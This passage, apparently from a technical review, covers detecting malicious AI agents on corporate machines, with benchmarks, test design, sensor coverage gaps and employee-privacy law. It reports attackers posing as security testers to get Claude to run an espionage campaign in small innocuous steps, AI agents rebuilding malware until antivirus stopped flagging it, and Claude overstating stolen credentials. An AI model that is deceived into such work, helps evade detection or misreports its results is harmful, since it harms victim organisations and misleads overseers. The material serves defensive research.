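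Theseus had an F1 score of 0.25 on THEIA, slightly below the list's 0.27. Lowering the threshold to 60% of its original value raised the score to 0.62. This is evidence that Theseus ranked the malicious processes well, but 0.62 is not a fair estimate of its performance, because the researchers could identify the better threshold only from the test results. They kept 0.25 as their main result.

*PIDSMAKER* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) provides a shared framework for comparing detectors, because earlier studies had prepared and split the data differently and used incompatible labels. It should make it easier to tell which detector is better on the DARPA data, but that data will still not resemble data from a modern office.

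#### Real companies

Xiao and colleagues measured part of that difference. For each process, they calculated the share of its records that showed behaviour absent from the training data. In the 2018 DARPA data, this share was below 20% for more than 96% of processes. On a real host, it was below 20% for only about 65% of processes, and for about a fifth it was 100%.

Detectors also performed worse on computers they weren't trained on. Average AUROC fell by about 27% when researchers trained the detectors on one host and tested them on another, and by about 38% between Windows and Linux. The five detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.61 against a real attack that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 against one that stole information, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

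The researchers kept each detector's published settings, so careful tuning might have improved these figures. They found the real attacks with hand-written rules and labelled malicious items by name, so the test excludes any attack the rules missed. Attackers had sometimes broken in before the recording began, so the detectors could have learned to treat malicious behaviour as normal, a risk that a company installing a detector today would also face.

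### Two benchmarks for investigating agents

Two benchmarks from the summer and autumn of 2026 test a later stage of the work, in which an AI agent has to reconstruct what happened from the logs of an attack.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, August 2026) contains 69 cases built from 23 attacks or parts of attacks. Each attack or part appears in three versions. One has only the core evidence, one adds some distracting records, and one has a broader sample of the original logs. The agent being tested has up to 15 turns to search the records, then submits an ordered list of the attacker's steps and cites records for each. A program checks whether the agent found evidence for each step, used that evidence, and put the step in the right order.

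The best of six model configurations got 39.6% of the 849 steps right at every stage. Some models failed to use evidence they had found. GPT-5.5 found 85% of the relevant records but cited only 62% in its reconstructed steps, and Llama 4 Scout found 72% and cited 34%. Larger models more often used what they had found but put it in the wrong order. In the theft example, an agent that made this mistake might conclude that the upload came before the script read the documents, which would make the theft look impossible.

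Distracting records made evidence harder to find. For attacks of two to five steps, every model found some evidence for every step when it had only the core records. With the broader logs, the models found evidence for 43% to 83% of the steps. Giving the agent more turns helped it find records but did not reliably improve its final account. In a test with one model on 12 cases, a structured workflow that checked each claim against the evidence reduced the share of relevant records left out of the answer from 40% to 5%.

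DiagChain's figures combine logs in which a step may be an attacker's action, a security alert or a single event, depending on the source. A score for long attacks therefore also reflects where the logs came from. One researcher checked all the reference answers and corrected none, and nobody repeated the check independently.

*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents a larger benchmark of 450 cases. Of these, 318 contain a single attack step, 122 contain several, and ten are hard cases with around 80 to 90 log files each. The agent receives no clues about the attack. It must produce a provenance graph of the processes, files, accounts and connections involved, along with a timeline and the matching ATT&CK techniques.

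The language model GLM-5.2 compares this graph with a reference graph and gives scores from 0 to 1. The table lists the best score that any combination of system and model achieved on each measure.

| What the judge compares | Best score |
|---|---|
| Individual attack steps | 0.89 |
| Steps in a longer attack, in any order | 0.77 |
| Order and causes of the steps | 0.65 |
| Entities, links and their details | 0.61 |
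| Overall account of the attack | 0.73 |

The team's own system, CyberProvenance, scored best on every measure except the second. It checks its account of an attack by reproducing the supposed steps on isolated machines and comparing the resulting records. This can expose a step that could not have happened as described. But a successful reproduction shows only that the step was possible, not that it was malicious, since harmless actions such as backups can also be reproduced.

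One error in CyberClear shows why causes are difficult to identify. A Python process had started a shell, which had started two other programs. The agent system AgentVerse connected Python directly to one of those programs and invented links between the two. All the programs in its account were real, but an analyst who relied on the links would misunderstand how the attack had spread.

Language models also produced much of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the evidence and drew the reference graphs, and GPT-4o checked them. Human experts then reviewed those that passed and removed cases with incomplete traces or too little evidence. Removing these cases makes the scores more meaningful, because nobody can fairly mark an answer that the logs do not support. It also means the remaining cases have more complete evidence than many real investigations, where sensors have lost events or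 never recorded them.

Both benchmarks use AI only to investigate attacks, and neither describes any of its attacks as the work of an AI agent. DiagChain takes its Windows cases from a simulation published in 2020, its Linux cases from a 2025 dataset and the rest from a collection of incidents in company and cloud systems. CyberClear draws on two public collections of staged attacks.

They also leave out false alarms, because every case contains an attack. An agent that assumed every set of logs showed an attack would hardly be penalised. In the illustrative company, 200 of the 202 investigations each day would begin with a harmless session, so an investigating agent would be most useful for recognising that there had been no attack. A benchmark could test this by adding cases whose correct answer is "no attack", including some that look suspicious.

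### A test that would fit the problem

None of the tests described so far combines live attacks by agents with a large amount of ordinary agent work on the same machines. A suitable test would start with programmers and office workers using real coding agents for their own tasks over several weeks, on Windows and Linux machines that contained no sensitive data. Attacking agents would then operate on those machines. If the testers kept attacks and ordinary work on separate machines, a detector could score well by learning to recognise the machines.

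Testers should include attacks by malware that calls a model, agents that an attacker runs from outside, and hijacked agents, and score each type separately. A detector that caught all the malware and none of the hijacked agents could still have a high average score. For some thefts, testers should also stage a legitimate job that reads the same files and uploads them to the same storage provider. These pairs would show whether a detector can distinguish theft from legitimate work or only flags large uploads.

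The team that builds the detector should not have seen the attack code used in the test. Splitting scripts at random is not enough to ensure this, because two scripts written by the same model from the same instructions may share function names or other fixed parts. Splitting by time is safer. The developers would train the detector on earlier records, choose its threshold on later ones, and then freeze it. The test would use attacks, agent versions and ordinary projects from after that date. Some benign agents should also be new, since a detector that works only until the next update to Claude Code or Codex would be expensive to maintain.

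Attackers should then have a chance to adapt. The testers could tell the attacking agent whether each attempt raised an alert, allow it a fixed number of further attempts, and report recall after the first, fifth and twentieth. Every detector would have to be tested this way, whereas the Cork experiment did this only for the signatures. The agent should also have to complete the theft each time, because a script can avoid detection by stealing nothing.

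A recording of the whole exercise would let other researchers test new detectors on the same events. It could not replace the live test, because a recorded attacker does not respond to a new detector.

The results should include the following:

- precision, recall and false-positive rate for sessions, processes and hosts, with confidence intervals;
- the share of attacks flagged before the attacker had caused harm, and the delay for the rest;
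- the time analysts spent on alerts, including false ones;
- scores for simple alternatives, such as signatures, a list of known programs and a single behavioural rule;
- scores with and without access to the agent's conversation with its model.

The last comparison would show how much a company gains by recording the user's request and what the agent read, instead of relying on ordinary telemetry.

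A hundred attacks of each kind would give useful estimates of recall. If a detector caught 95 of the hundred, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%. Estimating the false-positive rate takes far more data, and the practical way to get it is to run the detector at a real company for several weeks, recording the alerts it would have raised without blocking anything. Sophos already does this with some of its rules.

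Analysts would have to investigate those alerts, because some might be real attacks. They could also examine a random sample of the sessions that raised no alert, but this would rarely reveal a missed attack. If only one unflagged session in 2 million is malicious, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one. Estimates of recall will therefore have to come mainly from staged attacks, and their accuracy will depend on how realistic those attacks are.

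## Coverage gaps and the privacy cost of closing them

A detector can't classify activity that no sensor recorded. Tests usually take place on computers with working sensors, but employees may also run agents in virtual machines, on cloud services and on their own laptops. A company can close some of these gaps by collecting more records, most of which will be about its employees' ordinary work.

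### Nine classes of agent, six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the agents found on company computers into nine classes. They also divide the evidence that an agent can leave on a Windows machine into six layers:

- identity, such as a program's name, folder and publisher;
- runtime, such as its command line, the processes it starts and the libraries it loads;
- network, meaning its connections and the services at the other end;
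- installation, such as Windows' list of installed programs and the extensions in a code editor;
- configuration, such as settings folders and the address of a model service;
- history, meaning the traces that Windows and the agent keep of earlier use.

In the table, "main" means a layer usually gives strong evidence of that class, and "some" means its evidence is secondary or occasional. The ratings come from the researchers' experience building their detector, not from measured detection rates.

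| Class | Identity | Runtime | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line agents, such as Claude Code | Main | Main | Main | Some | Main | Main |
| Desktop agents, such as Claude Desktop | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Code editors built around AI, such as Cursor | Main | Some | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Assistants inside other editors, such as GitHub Copilot | Some | Some | Main | Main | Main | Some |
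| Programs that run models locally, such as Ollama | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main |
| Browsers with built-in agents, such as Comet | Main | Some | – | Main | Some | Main |
| Frameworks for building agents, such as CrewAI | – | Some | Main | Main | Some | – |
| Home-made agents | – | Main | Main | – | Some | – |
| Supporting software, such as servers that give agents tools | Some | Main | Some | Some | Main | – |

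No layer is a main source of evidence for all nine classes. The network comes closest, as a main source for seven. Its gap for browsers is deliberate, because Agent Detector ignores browser connections and leaves ordinary web use to the company's web filter. Runtime and configuration offer at least occasional evidence of every class, but a detector that used only one of them would often have little evidence.

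The layers differ because they depend on different facts about an agent. Installation records exist only if somebody installed a product, and connections only while a program is using the network. On the researchers' workstation, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers, including a code editor extension, settings folders and a dated project history. A short Python script with similar behaviour was identifiable only as Python, and left evidence in just two layers, through a connection to a model service and a shell it had started.

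Even good coverage becomes outdated as products change. An earlier version of Agent Detector's catalogue lacked one of the address ranges that Anthropic documents for its model service. It also treated a settings folder as evidence of GitHub Copilot's command-line agent after a different Copilot product had begun using the same folder. Canale and Soulis conclude that such a catalogue needs constant maintenance, like a list of antivirus signatures.

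The taxonomy describes agents that employees run, so it applies only partly to attacks. Malware that calls a model would probably look most like a home-made agent, with an unfamiliar program, a connection and some commands. A hijacked agent can belong to any class, and Claude Code would leave evidence in all six layers whether it was working for its user or an attacker. An attacker-run agent isn't in the table because it runs on another computer.

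### Where the host's records stop

Some agents are hard to find no matter how well a company maintains its catalogue, because they run where the usual sensor has no access.

| Gap | Why the usual sensor misses it | What would help | What the company would collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived home-made agent | It has no installer and may finish between scans | Continuous records of processes and connections | A detailed log of the working day |
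| Agent in a virtual machine or container | Its processes and connections are inside a separate system | A sensor inside that system | A second set of activity records |
| Agent on a cloud service | Its commands run on the provider's servers | The service's own activity logs | What employees had the service do |
| Agent on a personal device | The company has no sensor there | A sensor on the device, or a ban on using it for company data | Possibly records of private life |
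| Agent that uses a local model | Its requests never leave the computer | Records of local ports and loaded libraries | Somewhat more detail about each program |

For short-lived agents, Canale and Soulis suggest using Sysmon's record of internet name lookups, which identifies the process that made each one. A rule could fire when a process looks up a model service and then starts a shell. This would catch many agents that an hourly scan misses, but the company would have to record every lookup, including those for an employee's bank or doctor.

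Network monitoring also has gaps. A web filter may record that a laptop contacted a model service but not which program did so. It cannot detect the use of a model that runs on the laptop itself, and it may not cover a laptop outside the office. Some agents also reach their model through a relay, an intermediary with a different address that passes requests to the provider.

Analysing the timing and size of encrypted messages can reveal more. In studies that Canale and Soulis review, one method achieved an F1 score of 0.866 at identifying which agent produced the traffic, and another inferred the topic of 53% of a chatbot's replies. A company that adopted these methods to find agents could also learn what its employees were discussing with chatbots, without decrypting anything.

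A company can close some coverage gaps without collecting more data. It can allow only managed laptops to open its documents, which reduces the need to monitor personal ones. It can also remove employees' administrator rights, so that fewer people can switch a sensor off. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, so a day without one suggests that the sensor has failed or somebody has disabled it. None of these measures requires recording what employees type, but the first two can inconvenience people who need their own devices or administrator rights for their work.

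### What a model provider can observe

When an attacker uses a commercial model, the model's provider has records that no victim has. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese and state-sponsored.

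The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password, that looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity exposed it. It then spent ten days tracing the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The published report doesn't specify which measurement led to the detection, so other providers can't copy the method from it.

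Anthropic had the same difficulty as a host detector trying to tell a backup from a theft, because each step could have been legitimate. But Anthropic could also see the longer sequence of tasks and compare activity directed at many targets. Each victim could have recorded only the part of the activity that reached its own network.

The provider sees what happened on a victim's computer only indirectly. The tool output that an agent returns to the model may include file listings, passwords and stolen documents. Anthropic noticed that far more data was going into Claude than text was coming out, and took this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen material. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery. A victim's own records would be better evidence of whether a login succeeded or a file left the network.

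Providers also see more of an attack's preparation. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had found through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and had banned. Of these accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The victim may well record that movement, but it can't record someone writing malware on another computer. These proportions don't describe all malicious users, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to classify.

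Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware. When a product flagged a file, the agents changed and rebuilt it until the product stopped flagging it. A victim's antivirus software might catch the first version and miss the next, but the AI provider could observe the rebuilding. Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations.

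Attackers can make themselves harder for a provider to recognise. Google Threat Intelligence Group found groups using relays that pool many accounts from several providers, which can mask an individual attacker's pattern of requests. Criminals in Anthropic's 2026 report spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a key stolen from one victim. Requests made with such a key appear to come from the company that owns it. An attacker who runs an open model on their own hardware avoids the provider, so the victim has only its own records and any traces the attacker leaves.

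Code can suggest that an attacker used AI even when the AI provider has no record of the attacker's activity. Google didn't believe that criminals had used its Gemini model to develop their exploit for bypassing the second step of a login, but it concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped, partly because the script contained tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score. Defenders had to obtain the script to find this evidence.

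### What the two sides share

Providers and defenders already share some information. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic notified affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. It also shares technical indicators and descriptions of attackers' methods with government and industry, according to Guru and colleagues. Anthropic contributed results to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches and is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could describe attacks that an agent directs.

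Google has both kinds of evidence within one company. Its threat reports draw on Gemini, on incident investigations by Mandiant and on its own research. Its study of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that uses Gemini to operate a phone, led directly to protection on Android devices, where Play Protect now blocks known versions. Google also disabled the attacker's assets.

Different companies can also describe the same operation from different sides. Anthropic found that GTG-20006 had redirected guests on hotel Wi-Fi to malware, and notes that Microsoft published a report on the same method in July 2026. Such reports help defenders write detection rules, but they often appear months after the attacks. A private warning with addresses, file hashes and times would help a victim more, if the victim still had records from those times.

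Closer cooperation would also reduce privacy. For example, a company might send a provider a suspicious script and ask whether the provider's model wrote it. To answer, the provider would have to search its customers' conversations, most of which belong to people with no connection to the attack.

### What each kind of record reveals

The records a company might collect on its own computers differ greatly in how much they reveal about the people using them. The table takes five kinds of record, starting with the least intrusive, and applies each to the coding tool that packed and uploaded an employee's documents.

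| Record | What it adds to detection | What it can reveal about the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Program names | A coding tool started Python | Which tools they use and when they work |
| Command lines | The script's name and any arguments | Names of files, people and projects, and sometimes passwords |
| Script text | How the script chose the documents and where it was to send them | Details of their work, and personal data written into the code |
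| File contents | Whether the archive contained company secrets | Private letters, medical notes or pay details |
| Model conversations | What the employee requested and what the agent read afterwards | Questions, drafts, worries and the contents of any file the agent opened |

Even program names aren't anonymous. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their own detector's hourly list of active tools shows when a person works with an agent. Leaving out the user's name does little to hide who that person is, because a laptop usually belongs to one employee.

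Conversations are the most intrusive data to collect because they can include everything else in the table, from commands and scripts to the text of files. They are also the best evidence of whether an agent has departed from its user's request, which is why Zheng and colleagues designed AgentSight to copy them.

Monitoring employees' conversations with their agents helps mainly to detect hijacked agents. Malware that calls a model does so in a separate conversation, so a company could monitor unfamiliar programs more closely than approved ones, but it would then learn less about hijacked agents.

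No study has measured how much each kind of record improves detection on the same set of attacks. AgentSight's published tests did not compare detection with and without the conversation, so companies have to weigh a fairly clear loss of privacy against a benefit of unknown size.

There is also little evidence about what employees would accept. *My Privacy for their Security* (2022) surveyed people whose employers used security software, and 36 of 258 respondents (14%) agreed that the software gave them too few controls over their privacy. The other 86% were not necessarily satisfied with their controls. The survey predates widespread use of coding agents, so it can't show how employees would feel about an employer reading their conversations with these agents.

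### Necessity, proportionality and notice

In the European Union, a sensor that records identifiable employees must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Canale and Soulis explain that a private employer would normally rely on its legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent is rarely a sound basis because an employee can't easily refuse an employer. Clicking "I understand" on a notice therefore shows only that the employee was informed of the monitoring, not that they agreed to it.

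The employer may collect only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose. It must inform employees when it collects the data. If the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to their rights, it must also assess in advance whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume that a sensor on every laptop requires such an assessment.

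Under these tests, an employer could probably justify recording which programs ran more easily than keeping a permanent copy of every conversation. To justify copying conversations, it would have to explain why less intrusive records weren't enough and how it would limit access. The backup example provides part of that explanation, because ordinary records may not distinguish a backup from a theft. But a company that could allow uploads only to its own storage account would have a weaker case for reading what its employees wrote.

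The most relevant European guidance predates coding agents. In Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, examined the case of an employer that decrypts staff's web traffic to look for threats. It accepted that the employer had a legitimate interest in protecting its network but considered monitoring all online activity disproportionate. It advised employers to try less invasive methods first. If some decryption was strictly necessary, the equipment could store logs only when it detected an incident. AgentSight obtains the text in a different way, but using it on every company laptop would raise much the same concern.

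National law can add conditions. In France, an employer must tell employees about a monitoring device before using it to collect information about them, and a company with at least 50 employees must first consult its works council. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, generally considers permanent surveillance excessive. In December 2024 it fined a property company €40,000, partly for software that measured employees' inactivity and took regular screenshots. That software monitored productivity, so the decision doesn't settle how much a security sensor may record.

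New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email or internet use. The law exempts some system-protection measures that don't target individuals, and it doesn't require employers to show that monitoring is proportionate. A sensor that is acceptable in an international company's New York office could therefore need different settings, and a consultation with employees, in Paris.

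An employer can explain what a detector records, why, for how long and who may see it, without publishing the detector's rules or alert thresholds. Canale and Soulis contrast Agent Detector's notices with Microsoft's discovery of local agents. Microsoft's deployment guidance for that discovery states that users "are not notified or affected". A company that uses silent discovery must still inform its workforce by other means where the law requires it.

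### Ways to collect less, and what they cost

#### Leaving out content

Agent Detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files. It checks when an agent's history folder last changed, without opening the files inside. It records that an access key exists but not its value, and it keeps only the host name from the address of a model service. To collect these details, it has to read some sensitive settings briefly in memory, and other security software may wrongly flag this as an attack.

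This restraint does little to hinder the detection of unapproved agents, but it hinders the detection of attacks much more, because knowing that a coding tool is present doesn't show whether it is backing up data or stealing it.

#### Redaction

Software can instead collect detailed records and remove the sensitive parts. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector for AI agents, which Uber runs on employees' MacBooks. Automated scanning removes passwords and similar secrets from stored records where possible, and only security staff can access the records. Uber's legal, privacy and risk teams reviewed the system before deployment.

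Aggressive redaction may also delete important signals, according to *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models. Replacing every remote address with the same word, for example, would hide where an archive was sent, much as ANCHOR's "external" label can. Labels such as "company storage" and "new outside address" would preserve more evidence, but somebody would have to choose them before an attack, without knowing which details would matter.

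Researchers could measure how much redaction weakens detection by running a detector on the original records and again on the redacted ones. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) recommends this comparison for anonymised logs, along with a count of the sensitive details that remain. That count can be too low, because software that fails to recognise a name won't count it either. No study has made this comparison for attacks by AI agents, so nobody knows how many more attacks a detector would miss after redaction.

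Removing names from logs doesn't guarantee anonymity. Sun and colleagues warn that someone may still infer sensitive information from anonymised logs. A colleague might be able to identify an employee from an unusual project name and a regular working pattern.

#### Judging records locally

A company can keep its records away from outside model providers by running the detecting model itself. Sun and colleagues consider this safer, and report that in their detector, SHIELD, DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, matched or outperformed closed models. But SHIELD's headline precision on the simulated-company recordings depended partly on a closed model.

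DeepSeek-R1 is far too large for an ordinary laptop, so running it locally usually means using the company's own server. The records still leave the employee's computer, and the employer can still read them. A small model on the laptop would protect privacy better if it sent only a verdict, but SHIELD's results don't show how well such a model would work. Sun and colleagues also assume that an attacker can't reach the model, which would be risky if the model ran on the laptop the attacker had compromised.

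#### Keeping records for less time

Deleting records quickly limits what a curious manager or a thief could find, but it also leaves less for an investigator. Anthropic took ten days to trace the GTG-1002 campaign after detecting it. If a provider warned a victim at the end of such an investigation, and the victim kept its records for only a week, it would already have deleted those from the day of detection.

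Uber keeps its agent records for 13 months, which leaves plenty of time for such a warning but also builds up a long history of each employee's work. A company could delete detailed records after a few weeks and keep only a list of where each laptop had sent large uploads. A detector could use that list to check whether the backup's destination was new, but the list would be much less help in reconstructing an old attack. No study has compared how many attacks investigators can explain after different retention periods.

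#### Opening more records after an alert

Staged access is meant to limit the use of the most intrusive records to cases that need them. A sensor could continuously send program names and connections to the security team, but keep scripts and conversations encrypted on the laptop and delete them after a day. If there were an alert, the sensor would preserve the relevant part, and an analyst would need a colleague's approval to open it. *LLM4Log* describes a similar principle for language models, in which a company searches its logs internally and gives the model only short extracts.

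The benefit depends on the number of false alarms. If analysts at the hypothetical company with 202 alerts a day opened the conversation behind every alert, they would read conversations from about 200 innocent sessions to investigate two attacks. If a language model sorted the alerts first, as in that example, they would open about four conversations a day, two of them from innocent sessions. But the company would miss one in ten of the attacks that its first detector had caught, and possibly more if the model needed the conversation to judge them correctly.

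Staged access has other weaknesses. If an attack raises no alert, investigators will have nothing to examine once the laptop deletes the day's records, and an intruder might delete them sooner. Keeping the key on another computer would make the stored conversations harder to steal but wouldn't prevent their deletion. Storing a conversation also counts as processing personal data under the GDPR, even if nobody opens it, so the employer would still have to justify the temporary copy and tell employees about it.
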